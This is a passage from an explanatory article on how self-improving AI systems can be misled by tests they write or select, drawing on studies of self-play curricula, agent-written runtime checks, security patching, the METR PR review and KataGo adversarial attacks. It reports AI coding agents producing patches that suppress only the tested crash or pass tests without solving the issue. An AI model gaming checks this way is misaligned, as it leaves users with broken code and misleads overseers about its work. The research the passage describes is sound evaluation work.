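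Uncertainty about the requirements doesn't seem to explain the result. When the researchers also gave GPT-5.6 Sol the correct program to run, its validity rate rose from 94.4% to 98.4%, but its mutation score rose only from 37.7% to 38.1%. Suite size explains part of the result, since Sol's suites had about 80% fewer tests than the reference suites. But Claude Opus 5's suites were only about 9% smaller than the reference suites and still missed almost half the mutants. Egashira and colleagues often found that agents had tested the core functions but left out edge cases and combinations of inputs.

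Some misses come from weak checks rather than missing cases. One agent requested a completion script for the Elvish command shell and checked only that the result was long and mentioned some commands, so a script for a different shell passed. The mutation score therefore reflects both problems. It also doesn't estimate how many real faults a suite would catch, because the researchers spread the mutants evenly over the specification, whereas real faults may cluster. However, the specifications were unusually helpful. On 30 applications with extensive developer documentation, Sol's mutation score was 25.5% with the benchmark's specifications and 4.0% with the developers' own documents.

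### Curricula that adjust to the solver

Some systems avoid the problem of easy tests by making new tasks harder as the model improves. In R-Zero, by Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), one copy of a language model, the Challenger, writes maths questions, and another copy, the Solver, answers each question ten times. There is no answer key, so the system treats the most common answer as correct. The Challenger's reward is 1 − 2|p − ½|, where p is the share of answers that match the most common one, minus a penalty for repetition. Before the penalty, the reward is highest when half of the answers match. The system then trains the Solver only on questions for which 3 to 7 of the ten answers match.

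This is a sensible way to choose training material, because a model learns little from questions it always or never gets right. But it also means that the Solver's rate of agreement on the selected questions will be between 30% and 70%, however much the Solver improves or deteriorates.

Huang and colleagues also measured real accuracy on 200 questions sampled from each of the first three rounds. They treated answers from GPT-4o, a stronger model, as correct. The table compares these results with the Solver's average on seven public maths benchmarks.

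| Round | Solver's accuracy on that round's questions | Same Solver's accuracy on round-one questions | Average on public benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.0% | 59.0% | 48.06 |
| 2 | 51.5% | 57.0% | 48.44 |
| 3 | 50.5% | 61.0% | 49.12 |

Accuracy on each round's new questions fell by 8.5 points while the benchmark average rose by about one point. The first Solver scored only 47.0% on the third round's questions, so they were harder for it. The third column keeps the questions fixed, which makes the scores comparable, but a two-point difference on 200 questions could easily be chance.

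A low score may also mean that the questions no longer make sense. In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) sampled 200 questions from each of five R-Zero rounds and had a stronger model check them. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. Among the fifth-round questions that R-Zero's filter kept, the share was even lower, at 27.64%. A question with a missing condition or a contradiction tends to get scattered answers, which the filter takes as a sign of the right difficulty.

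To test whether this harmed the Solver, Li and colleagues trained the same model on two sets of 1,273 questions. The sets shared 766 valid questions. The other 507 were invalid in the original set and repaired in the second. The model averaged 49.91 on the benchmarks after training on the repaired set, compared with 46.54 after training on the original set.

They also found that three types of question made up 59.5% of a sample from the fifth round. R-Zero, which penalises repetition by comparing wording, had split the largest type into 22 groups. *R-Diverse*, another 2026 successor, describes the same weakness and adds that R-Zero-style methods compare questions only within the current batch, so the Challenger can return to old types in later rounds.

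After ten rounds, R-Zero's benchmark average was 11.57 points below the untrained model's. The Solver's agreement rate on its training questions could not have revealed the decline, because the filter kept that rate in the same range throughout. Li and colleagues' version, which rejects invalid questions and compares questions by what they ask rather than how they are worded, finished 5.75 points above the untrained model.

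Other systems aim for a different level of difficulty, with a similar consequence. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one model writes coding tasks and solves them, while a Python interpreter supplies the answers. The reward for writing a task is zero if the model always or never solves it, and otherwise 1 minus its success rate, so the reward is highest for tasks it rarely solves. In *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026), the task-writing model gets a higher reward when a judging model gives the solver's answers low scores.

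All these projects measure progress with tasks from outside the training loop. Zhao, Wu and colleagues report average gains of 10.9 and 15.2 points in mathematics for two models trained only on coding tasks the models had written themselves. Chu and colleagues used 14 benchmarks and found that their system improved through ten rounds, while R-Zero peaked after two. They stopped training each method when its average began to fall and reported the best version before the drop. They therefore used the same benchmarks to choose the versions and to score them, which tends to raise every method's score slightly. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) instead starts with a fixed set of hard problems and tracks the cumulative share that the system has solved. Writing easier problems can't inflate this figure, but because it is cumulative, it also can't fall if the model loses an ability.

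Even on fixed benchmarks, scores depend on how the evaluation is run. The same untrained model, Qwen3-4B-Base, averaged 42.57 on the seven maths benchmarks in Huang and colleagues' main results, 44.31 in Chu and colleagues' and 46.17 in Li and colleagues'. Those differences are larger than R-Zero's gains from one round to the next, so only scores from the same evaluation set-up are worth comparing.

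### When the order survives

A gate can still work when its tests are easier than real use. Researchers had for years compared image classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new ImageNet test set, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on the new photographs, but the models ranked in largely the same order. When one model beat another on the old set, its lead tended to be slightly larger on the new one.

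The researchers attributed the drop mainly to slightly harder images. They had also made versions of the new set that differed in how readily human workers agreed with an image's label. Choosing the images with the most agreement raised average accuracy by about 14 points, to slightly above its level on the original set. So a small change in how people select the cases can shift every score by more than the gap between many of the models, while leaving their ranking mostly intact.

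If one policy is at least as good as another on every kind of case, its weighted average is at least as high whatever the weights. Easier tests then inflate the scores without changing which policy ranks higher, unless they are so easy that both get full marks. The order can reverse only if one policy is better on some kinds of case and worse on others. In the ImageNet comparison, models that did better on easy images generally did better on hard ones too.

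That pattern may not hold for a self-improving system. An edit to a program often fixes one case and breaks another, and the gate will accept a candidate that does worse on rarely tested cases if it improves enough on common ones. Developers can guard against this by reporting results separately for each kind of case and requiring that the candidate be no worse on any of them. In the example, separate scores would reveal the drop from 20% to 5% on hard cases if there were enough hard tests to measure it. With no hard tests, the candidate would look better than the current version.

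### Why the evaluator must widen its coverage

Truong and colleagues study this limit as a game between an evaluator and a developer. The evaluator wants models that do well on all the tasks that matter to society, but knows only some of those tasks. The developer wants a high score. Truong and colleagues prove that if the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tasks, no scoring rule can guarantee the best result for society, because there is always some possible set of unknown tasks for which the model with the highest score isn't the most useful one.

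Keeping the tasks secret and drawing one at random can help, because the developer must then prepare for every task it thinks might come up. The loss to society is at most 4B × TV, where B is the largest possible difference between two models on any task and TV is the distance between the tasks the developer expects and those that matter. If the developer knows about important tasks that the evaluator has missed, and wrongly believes the evaluator might use them, it will train for those too.

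The benefit fades as the developer sees more of the tests. If there are N possible tasks, the evaluator reveals k of them in each round, and the developer's expectations are correct at the start, then the upper limit on the loss after t rounds is 4B × kt/(kt + N). With 400 possible tasks and four revealed per round, this limit reaches half its maximum after 100 rounds.

An evaluator can restore the incentive in Truong and colleagues' model by continually discovering gaps and adding tasks to fill them. They suggest that it could learn of gaps from users' reports of failures or from audits of its coverage. They simulated this with 400 questions from a public benchmark and an evaluator that at first knew only tasks involving four of eight skills. The loss kept growing without corrections, but with them it rose at first and then shrank, and it ended lower when the evaluator corrected its tests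 faster.

A system that writes its own tests plays both roles in this game, so it can't keep a test secret from itself. Only the need for outside feedback carries over directly. Finding new tasks may not be the hardest part. Truong and colleagues note that HELM, a large public evaluation project, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while researchers produced hundreds every year.

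## Tests that measure only part of the task

The membership check passed the faulty median program because it measured only one property of a correct answer. A local metric measures performance on one component of the task, over a short period or against a closely related policy, instead of on the whole task. Local metrics are useful because they are quick, need few resources and often help developers locate a fault. But a system that keeps every change that raises a local metric may improve on what the metric measures while its performance on the whole task stays the same or gets worse.

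### Patches that pass the tests and fail the review

A common way to test a security fix is to rerun the program on the input that used to crash it. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026) describes a study in which researchers at Northwestern University gave coding agents 112 real security bugs. One bug was in the programming language PHP. A patch could correct the faulty logic, or it could raise an error whenever the inputs looked unusual. Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's existing tests, but the second also breaks calls that PHP is supposed to handle. Only the test that the maintainers wrote for the real fix distinguishes them.

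About a third of the patches by Claude Opus 4.7 that stopped the crash failed the maintainers' tests. The true share of bad patches may be somewhat lower, because the benchmark marked at least one correct fix as a failure when the agent's own test clashed with the maintainers' test file. A benchmark that checks only whether the crash stops can't detect these failures. *PatchBench* (2026) reports that Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 97.3% of 300 tasks on an existing security benchmark. It warns that a patch can pass by suppressing only the crash being tested, and that the agent may have memorised published fixes.

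*Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measured a similar gap for ordinary coding tasks. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code. Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI patches from five models, without being told whether a person or an AI had written each one. For the main comparison, METR sent them only patches that had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68%. METR therefore divided the approval rates for AI patches by 0.68 so that ordinary disagreement between reviewers would not count against the models.

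Even after this correction, the maintainers' approval rate averaged 24 percentage points below the tests' pass rate, and they would not have merged roughly half of the passing patches. Some of these patches had only stylistic problems, which the tests didn't measure. Others broke code elsewhere in the project or failed to solve the reported problem.

The gap appeared in all three projects and ranged from 18 to 43 points. METR found only weak evidence that it was growing over time. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer can usually revise a patch after review. The study therefore doesn't show that the models couldn't write acceptable patches. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better.

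The tests were much more reliable when they rejected a patch than when they passed one. Maintainers looked at a small sample of failing patches for 27 issues and found that the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one issue.

Estimates of the length of task a model can handle also depend on whether success is judged by tests or by maintainers. METR calculated the task length, in human working time, at which each model succeeds half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes based on test results and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. Both figures are rough because the benchmark's tasks cover too narrow a range of lengths.

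### Checks that stay silent while the program fails

People wrote the tests in those studies, but *Blind to What They Can Fix* examined runtime checks that agents wrote for their own programs. These checks monitor a program as it runs and raise an alarm if something seems wrong.

The agents, mainly Codex, wrote programs for five tasks. Seaquest and Kangaroo are arcade games, and Craftax is a survival game. In service autoscaling, the program adds and removes copies of a simulated online service to meet its targets. In AppWorld, it compiles a daily report from simulated apps. Each agent ran its program, studied the failures and revised the code, keeping versions based only on how well they performed the task. In some program formats, the agent was also told to state the assumptions behind the program's rules and write a check for each one. The improvement process did not reward checks for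 detecting failures.

The researchers then froze the programs and changed their environments while keeping the tasks possible. Isolated Codex sessions wrote most of the changes without seeing the programs. A program failed if it kept less than half of its original performance over ten episodes. A detector missed the failure if it raised an alarm in fewer than half of those episodes.

They compared the agents' checks with three detectors outside the programs. The outcome rule raises an alarm when the program's success count in an episode falls below half its usual average. The general monitor learns the normal ranges of many statistics from 20 ordinary runs and raises an alarm when a statistic leaves its range. The table gives the results for Codex's programs.

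| Task | Failures | Missed by own checks | Missed by outcome rule | Missed by general monitor | Changed cases with a working program in which the general monitor raised an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 168 | 52% | 7% | 5% | 69% |
| Kangaroo | 22 | 55% | 9% | 18% | 58% |
| Service autoscaling | 25 | 64% | 8% | 0% | 52% |
| AppWorld | 28 | 89% | Not available | 61% | 40% |
| Craftax | 8 | 0% | 25% | 0% | 100% |

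One Seaquest program shows how a correct check can miss a complete failure. The player steers a submarine and rescues divers. The program checked that reaching a diver added one to the number on board. After one of the changes, divers swam away whenever the submarine came near. The submarine never reached a diver, so the check had nothing to test and reported no errors in any of the ten episodes. Rescues fell from 3.6 per episode to zero.

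The absence of a warning from such checks is therefore weak evidence that a program works. In Seaquest, Codex's checks on parts of the task gave no warning in 77% of the changed cases where the program still worked and in 52% of those where it failed, a likelihood ratio of about 1.5. The outcome rule, a simple measure of the whole task, was much more informative. It gave no warning in 89% of the working cases and 7% of the failing ones, a ratio of about 13.

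These percentages are less certain than they look in the table. Programs often failed for the same reason, and five changes caused 187 of the 295 Seaquest failures in the full study, which included programs without checks. When the researchers allowed for the small number of programs and changes, the 95% interval for Codex's misses was 32% to 71% in Seaquest and 13% to 91% in Kangaroo. Craftax had only eight failures, too few to show that the checks there were generally better.

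Making the existing checks more sensitive did not solve the problem in Seaquest. Observations contradicted the checks during normal play too, so no alarm threshold caught most failures without many false alarms. The researchers got better results by adding statistics from the execution records to the checks, without changing the programs. When they added statistics chosen for their relevance to the change, misses fell from 52% to 4%. With the same number of unrelated statistics, misses were still at 50%. Adding 32 statistics at random also reduced misses to 4%, so the records contained plenty of evidence that the checks had not used.

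The agents could usually repair the failures, too. When the researchers called Codex back without telling it what had changed, it repaired 69 of the 77 Seaquest failures that had raised no alarm, and all such failures in service autoscaling and AppWorld. But in simulated ten-day Seaquest deployments, even a perfect repairer would have added almost nothing if it had to wait for the program's own checks to raise an alarm.

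### Telling the agent what its checks are for

Codex's checks improved when the researchers added one paragraph to the instructions explaining that the program would run unattended and that only a broken check could call the agent back. In new sets of 16 programs, misses fell from 69% to 6% in Seaquest and from 95% to 0% in AppWorld.

In Seaquest, every program written with the new paragraph checked that rescues continued within a time limit, while none written under the standard instructions did. Without these progress checks, the new programs would have missed 70% of their failures. Codex still wrote the same kinds of component checks, but added a measure of the whole task. But false alarms also rose, from 6% to 10% of unchanged episodes.

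In AppWorld, the program can't determine whether its report is correct, so Codex instead compared independent ways of getting the same information. For example, it checked that a filtered query returned the same entries as filtering the full list.

In the games, the original result may show only that the researchers had not explained what they wanted, since the standard instructions did not mention deployment or calling the agent back. But the standard AppWorld instructions did say that the program would run alone and that a failed check would raise an alarm, and Codex's checks still missed 95% of failures there. Even with the added paragraph of explanation, three open models' checks missed 84%, 87% and 100% of AppWorld failures.

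Asking for as much coverage as possible caused the opposite problem. The researchers asked Codex to write separate Seaquest monitors that recorded every kind of object and the range of every number. These monitors missed no failures but raised alarms in 99.8% of unchanged episodes. The researchers then told Codex to test each monitor on normal episodes it had set aside. Every monitor passed Codex's final test without a false alarm, but the false alarm rate in the researchers' evaluation was still 99.6%. The final tests typically used only six recorded episodes, too few to show how much normal play varies.

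The general monitor had a milder version of this problem, because it reacted to harmless changes as well as harmful ones. In simulated autoscaling deployments, it triggered a repair session in 83% of cases, compared with 42% for the program's own checks. Performance over the ten days was 89% of the original program's with the general monitor and 74% with the program's own checks. If each session meant losing one day's work, these figures would fall to 81% and 70%. The general monitor would lose its advantage only if each session meant losing more than 3.7 days' work. However, the sessions it triggered were a net loss where the program still worked.

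The researchers had recorded 120 predictions before collecting the data. Of these, 69 held, 36 (30%) failed, 14 remained undecided and one held for four of five models. In some of the failed predictions, the researchers had underestimated the agents. For example, they had expected Codex's checks to keep missing at least 30% of Seaquest failures and half of AppWorld failures after Codex learned what the checks were for.

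### An agent's score and the quality of its descendants

A test can also cover too short a time. When a system modifies itself, a new version matters both for what it can do now and for the versions it will produce later. An edit that improves how an agent diagnoses its mistakes may leave its current score unchanged but still lead to much better successors.

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, call this capacity for further improvement metaproductivity. They measure it over a clade, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants. The clade metaproductivity (CMP) of an agent a is the performance that the best agent in its clade can be expected to reach by the end of the search:

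CMP(a) = the expected value of max U(a′), for agents a′ in the clade of a when the search ends.

Here U(a′) is the share of tasks that a′ solves. This form of the definition assumes that the search can correctly identify the best agent.

This value can't be known in advance, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates it by dividing the number of tests passed by an agent's clade (the agent and its existing descendants) by the number taken. Suppose each agent takes 10 tests. Agent A passes 6 and its two children pass 5 and 4, while agent B passes 5 and its two children pass 7 and 6. The estimates are 15/30, or 50%, for A and 18/30, or 60%, for B. The search will usually modify B next, even though A itself scored higher. It chooses partly at random, so it still sometimes picks agents with few results.

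Wang and colleagues compared this method with the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), which both favour parents with high benchmark scores of their own. They correlated the measure each method uses to choose parents with the best score later found among an agent's descendants, giving more weight to agents with more test results. A correlation of 1 means a perfect linear relation, and 0 means none. The table also gives the score of the best agent each method found on Polyglot and on a 60-task sample of SWE-bench.

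| Method | Correlation, SWE-bench sample | Correlation, Polyglot | Best agent, SWE-bench sample | Best agent, Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | – | – | 40.0% | 20.3% |
| SICA | 0.444 | 0.274 | 50.0% | 25.4% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.285 | 0.383 | 53.3% | 27.1% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 0.778 | 0.626 | 56.7% | 30.5% |

An agent's own score therefore predicted only weakly how well its descendants would do. Squaring the correlations for the two older methods shows that a linear prediction would explain only about 8% to 20% of the variation.

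The new method has an advantage in this comparison because it can use the results of an agent's descendants. Wang and colleagues removed the branch containing the best descendant before calculating the estimate, so that its score wasn't used to predict itself. Without the extra weight for agents with more test results, the new method's lead on the SWE-bench sample was much smaller (0.512 compared with 0.444 for SICA).

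The final scores are weaker evidence for the method than the correlations. On 60 tasks, the difference between 53.3% and 56.7% is two tasks. In a larger run on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the agent improved from 53.2% to 61.4%. It also improved from 34.8% to 40.1% on tasks from a related benchmark that the search had not used. This suggests the agent really became better at coding, but the larger run didn't include the older search methods, so it doesn't show that choosing parents by clade caused the improvement.

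Wang and colleagues also prove that a system with access to every agent's true CMP could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine, under simplifying assumptions such as that only the final agent's performance counts and that searching for proofs uses no resources. The theorem doesn't guarantee that test results will give a good estimate of CMP.

The estimate doesn't help a gate that must decide immediately, because a new agent has no descendants and its estimate is just its own score. A system can correct a short-sighted judgement later only if it keeps the versions that looked unpromising. Looking further ahead also doesn't fix a benchmark that measures the wrong thing, so a clade whose members all do well on it may still be the wrong one to develop.

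### Beating the previous version without getting better

If version 2 scores higher than version 1 on a fixed test, and version 3 scores higher than version 2, then version 3 also scores higher than version 1. Direct contests between versions don't guarantee this. Version 3 could beat version 2, and version 2 could beat version 1, but version 1 could still beat version 3.

Suppose a system plays rock-paper-scissors and its gate accepts any candidate that beats the incumbent. The incumbent always plays rock. A candidate that always plays paper wins every game and replaces it. Scissors then replaces paper, and rock replaces scissors. After three such replacements, the system is running the program it started with. Against an opponent who chooses at random, each version wins a third of its games, draws a third and loses a third.

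A similar cycle can occur in tasks without opponents, even if the gate runs the incumbent on each round's new tests, because it still compares only neighbouring versions. Suppose three situations are equally common in real use and the versions have these success rates:

| Version | Situation A | Situation B | Situation C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 60% | 30% | 60% |
| 2 | 30% | 90% | 60% | 60% |
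| 3 | 60% | 30% | 90% | 60% |

If the first round's tests cover only B and C, version 2 beats version 1 by 75% to 45%. If the next tests cover only A and C, version 3 beats version 2 by the same margin. If the third tests cover only A and B, version 1 beats version 3, also by the same margin. The gate has recorded three gains of 30 points, while average performance across A, B and C has stayed at 60%.

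Keeping all the old tests would stop this cycle, because the versions tie once the tests cover every situation equally. In rock-paper-scissors, the system could reject any candidate that loses to an earlier version. Starting from rock, it would accept paper and then reject scissors, which loses to rock. But paper would still lose every game to an opponent who plays scissors, so comparing candidates with old versions can keep old weaknesses from returning without revealing new ones.

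AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself, used a gate of this kind. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues reported in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017) that a new network replaced the best one so far only if it won more than 55% of 400 games between them. The program became far stronger than any human player, so beating the previous version can be a useful sign of progress.

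However, a program that beats ordinary opponents can still lose to others. In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues first showed that they could train an adversary to exploit KataGo, a leading Go program that had also learned from self-play. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* reports that the adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the ring, a danger KataGo failed to recognise. The adversary was otherwise a weak player, and human amateurs beat it easily.

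Tseng, McLean and colleagues later tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024): training on positions built to resemble the attack, repeated rounds of training against new adversaries, and a different type of neural network. Some of the defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained adversaries beat all three. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the ring. This weakness may hardly matter to someone who uses KataGo to analyse ordinary human games, but it matters a great deal if the system will face opponents who are looking for it.

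### When improving a part is safe

A local metric is sound when improving the part it measures cannot harm performance on the whole task. Suppose whole-task performance J depends on the scores m₁, …, mₖ of k parts, and never falls when one score rises and the others stay the same. A change that raises m₁ then won't lower J if it doesn't lower any other score. A test of the first part alone can't show whether the change meets this condition, because it doesn't measure the other parts.

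For example, suppose a program reads invoices and then calculates the tax on them. It reads 90% of invoices correctly and calculates the right tax on 80% of those, so it handles 72% correctly overall. A new reading step that gets 95% right should raise the total to 76%. But if it also writes dates in a format that the tax step sometimes misreads, and tax accuracy drops to 70%, the total falls to 66.5%. A test of the reading step alone shows a gain of five percentage points in both cases.

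Developers can sometimes rule out such side effects. If a new sorting routine returns the same output as the old one for every input, but faster, a speed test is usually enough to justify the change. If an agent will produce no more successors, its current score is the right measure, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine does choose its final agent this way. As with easier tests, comparing a candidate with the previous version is safe if the candidate is no worse in any situation that occurs in deployment.

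Even when these conditions don't hold, a local test can justify rejecting a candidate if success is impossible without passing it. A patch that leaves the crash in place hasn't fixed the bug, even if its style is good. But accepting a candidate requires a measure of the whole task, which may be hard to get. The Seaquest programs could count their rescues, but the AppWorld programs couldn't check whether their reports were correct.

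## Tests that share the author's mistaken assumptions

A wrong program can pass even a test of the whole task on realistic cases if the same author wrote both and misunderstood the task. Suppose a shop gives free delivery on orders of £50 or more, counting the price after any discount. A programmer thinks the shop counts the price before the discount and writes the checkout program that way. A customer with £60 of goods and a £15 discount should pay for delivery, because her order comes to £45, but the program gives her free delivery. If the same programmer writes the tests, the program will probably pass them all.

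### Wrong expected answers and missing inputs

The mistaken belief can get into the tests in two ways. The programmer may include a discounted order and wrongly give "free delivery" as the expected answer. Or the programmer may test only orders without a discount, because discounts seem unrelated to delivery. Every expected answer is then correct, but none of the tests can reveal the mistake.

A wrong expected answer and a missing case have different effects when the system proposes a candidate that applies the right rule. The candidate fails the suite that contains the wrong answer, so the gate rejects it and keeps the faulty program. Passing that suite is evidence that a program is faulty. Both programs pass the suite that has no discounted orders, so passing it doesn't show which one is correct. A developer who already has a correct program can find the wrong answer by running that program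 on the tests, but this won't reveal the missing orders. The developer could find those by comparing the tests with a log of real orders.

*TDD-Agent*, by Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), includes an example of how a program and its expected answers can come from the same idea. A language model was given a puzzle about a game in which the player spends and collects energy to score points. The prompt told the model to write test cases before the program and to derive each expected answer step by step. The model first worked out a strategy for the game, then applied it to small cases to calculate the expected answers. The strategy was right, but if it had been wrong, the program and the expected answers would probably have been wrong in the same way. Only two of the four cases offered some protection, because they repeated examples from the puzzle, which came with official answers.

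### Why separate authors fail on the same inputs

Software engineers studied this problem long before language models could write tests. In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions and takes the majority's answer. Some engineers also proposed testing programs by running two versions on many inputs and assuming that the output was right whenever they agreed. This works only if the versions seldom fail on the same inputs.

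It is tempting to assume that people who never talk to each other make unrelated mistakes. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this is usually too optimistic. Let θ(x) be the share of programmers in some population whose program would fail on input x. If we pick two of these programmers at random, both of their programs fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs that occur in real use gives

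P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The second step follows from the definition of variance. E[θ] is the mean failure rate, and its square is the probability that both fail if their failures are independent. The variance measures how much the inputs differ in difficulty. It is zero only if all inputs that occur in practice are equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

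For example, suppose a program has a 0.01 chance of failing on each of the easy inputs, which make up 90% of the total, and a 0.5 chance on each of the hard ones. The mean failure rate is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.059. If two such programs failed independently, they would both fail with probability 0.059², or about 0.0035. Under the model, the probability is 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.5², or roughly 0.025, about seven times as high. The programs fail together more often because the same inputs are hard for both, even though the programmers haven't influenced each other.

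When a system evaluates itself, the program and its tests have the same author. Eckhardt and Lee's model doesn't cover this situation. In the extreme case, where the author repeats every mistake in the program when writing the tests, the expected answer is wrong whenever the program is.

| Source of the expected answers | Program and expected answer both wrong | Share of the program's failures with a wrong expected answer |
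|---|---|---|
| An author whose mistakes are independent | 0.35% | 6% |
| Another author from the same population | 2.5% | 43% |
| The same author, repeating every mistake | 5.9% | 100% |

If a program and an expected answer are both wrong but differ from each other, the test still fails. The table therefore gives upper limits on the errors that wrong expected answers can hide, though inputs missing from the tests can hide more.

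Adding authors reduces failures less than it would if their mistakes were independent. With three versions and a majority vote, the failure rate in this example would be 1.0% if the versions failed independently. The model gives 5.0%, only slightly below the 5.9% for a single version. No number of extra versions would bring it below 5%, because each version is as likely to be wrong as right on the hard inputs. On inputs that most programmers get wrong, adding more versions to the vote makes a wrong result more likely.

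Eckhardt and Lee also gave a milder example, in which no more than 10% of versions fail on any given input and a single version fails about twice in 10,000 runs. To fail less than once in a billion runs, a system would need 5 versions if failures were independent, but 17 according to the model. They had to make up how difficulty varies across inputs, because there was little real data on it.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

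Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random test cases. The researchers then ran all the programs on a million more cases and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

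Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases. If failures were independent, their individual failure rates would imply only about 126 such cases. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which isn't true when the computer works with limited precision. A programmer who believes this could easily use cosines to calculate a test's expected answers too, and get the same wrong results. Other students checked whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them. If the points are in line, that angle can be either 0 or 180 degrees, and the students forgot one of these possibilities. A programmer who forgets an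 arrangement of the points will probably leave it out of the tests as well.

Programs that share a fault don't always fail on the same cases. The mistake about cosines caused between 71 and 206 failures in each affected program, but it made more than one program fail on the same case only eight times.

Knight and Leveson suggested that programmers made the same mistakes because some parts of a problem are hard for everyone, or because compilers and tests catch individual slips more easily than common misconceptions. They didn't think the specification was to blame, since researchers had already corrected it after an earlier experiment. They also warned that the result might not apply to other programs, because the ones they studied were at most about 1,000 lines long and most of the students who wrote them had little professional experience.

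AI models show a similar pattern. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with coding agents and counted 429 joint failures, when about 115 would be expected if the failures were independent. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) also found more joint failures than independence would predict, on programming-contest problems.

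### Why more tests add so little

A short calculation shows why an author who shares the program's mistake can't make up for it by writing more tests. Suppose a program is wrong, and let q be the probability that its tests share the mistake, so that none of them can catch it. Otherwise, each test has an independent probability d of catching it. The wrong program then passes n tests with probability

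q + (1 − q)(1 − d)ⁿ.

The second term shrinks as n grows, but the first doesn't change. If q is 0.3 and d is 0.2, a wrong program has a 53% chance of passing 5 tests, a 30.1% chance of passing 30 and a 30.0% chance of passing 300. Even if every correct program passes, the likelihood ratio of a pass cannot exceed 1/0.3, or about 3.3.

Testing also changes which mistakes remain, because it removes most of the errors the tests can catch. In this example, shared mistakes account for 30% of wrong programs before testing, 80% of wrong programs that pass 10 tests and more than 99% of those that pass 30. If a system has thoroughly debugged its policy against its own tests and the policy is still wrong, the reason is probably a mistake that the tests share. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a related trade-off in N-version systems, where debugging makes each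 version more reliable but may make the versions less diverse.

### One false sentence in the task description

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Trap*, introduced a false assumption and measured its effect on the tests. They gave language models short coding tasks from three public benchmarks and, in one condition, added a false sentence. On two benchmarks, the sentence guaranteed that the input was already sorted, and on the third it set a limit on the input's size. The task itself and the hidden tests that judged the final program stayed the same.

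For each task, a model wrote 64 candidate programs from a description. A model given the same description then wrote tests, and the system selected the candidate that passed the largest share of them. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on HumanEval+, a set of Python tasks.

| | Original description | With the false sentence |
|---|---|---|
| First program is correct | 83.65% | 69.44% |
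| At least one of the 64 programs is correct | 90.54% | 84.00% |
| Selected program is correct | 85.81% | 72.00% |
| A correct program was available, but the system selected a wrong one | 4.73% | 12.00% |

The false sentence lowered correctness after selection by 13.81 percentage points. Part of the drop came from the programs, as the share of tasks with any correct program to choose from fell by 6.54 points. The other 7.27 points, about half of the drop, came from the tests, because the system more often failed to select a correct program when one was available.

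This was the largest drop among the 11 combinations of model and benchmark. The average drop was 8.43 points, and passed-over programs accounted for 4.31 of those points. Passed-over programs became more common in all 11 combinations, although the increase was statistically significant in only four when each was tested separately. Selecting by tests was still better than taking the first program.

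One of the selected programs assumed that after the first even number in a list, all the later numbers would be even. This doesn't follow from the false sentence, because [2, 3, 4] is sorted but has an odd number after the 2. The tests contained no list that broke the assumption, and the system chose this program over a correct one that checked every number.

He and colleagues then counted the tests with unsorted lists, the only ones that could expose the false sentence about sorting, on the two benchmarks where that sentence was used. The share of such tests fell by between 9.6 and 18.9 percentage points, depending on the model and benchmark. The largest fall was for the 32B model on HumanEval+, from 40.6% to 21.8%. As a control, the researchers put a true but irrelevant sentence in the same place. It changed the share by no more than about 3 points, so simply adding a sentence doesn't explain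 the effect.

Another experiment kept the programs that Qwen-7B had written with the false sentence and removed the sentence only from the test writer's instructions. The share of tasks in which the system passed over a correct program fell by 2.9 percentage points when Qwen-7B wrote the tests, 4.3 points when GPT-4o-mini wrote them and 7.9 points when Qwen-32B did. Since the programs were the same, the improvement must have come from the tests.

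Adding tests hardly helped if the test writer still saw the false sentence. With Qwen-7B on HumanEval+, 30 tests per task left as many correct programs unselected as 5 tests did. On MBPP, another set of Python tasks, the share of correct programs left unselected fell by 2.6 points with the extra tests, but it also fell by 1.9 points when the test writer saw the irrelevant sentence instead.

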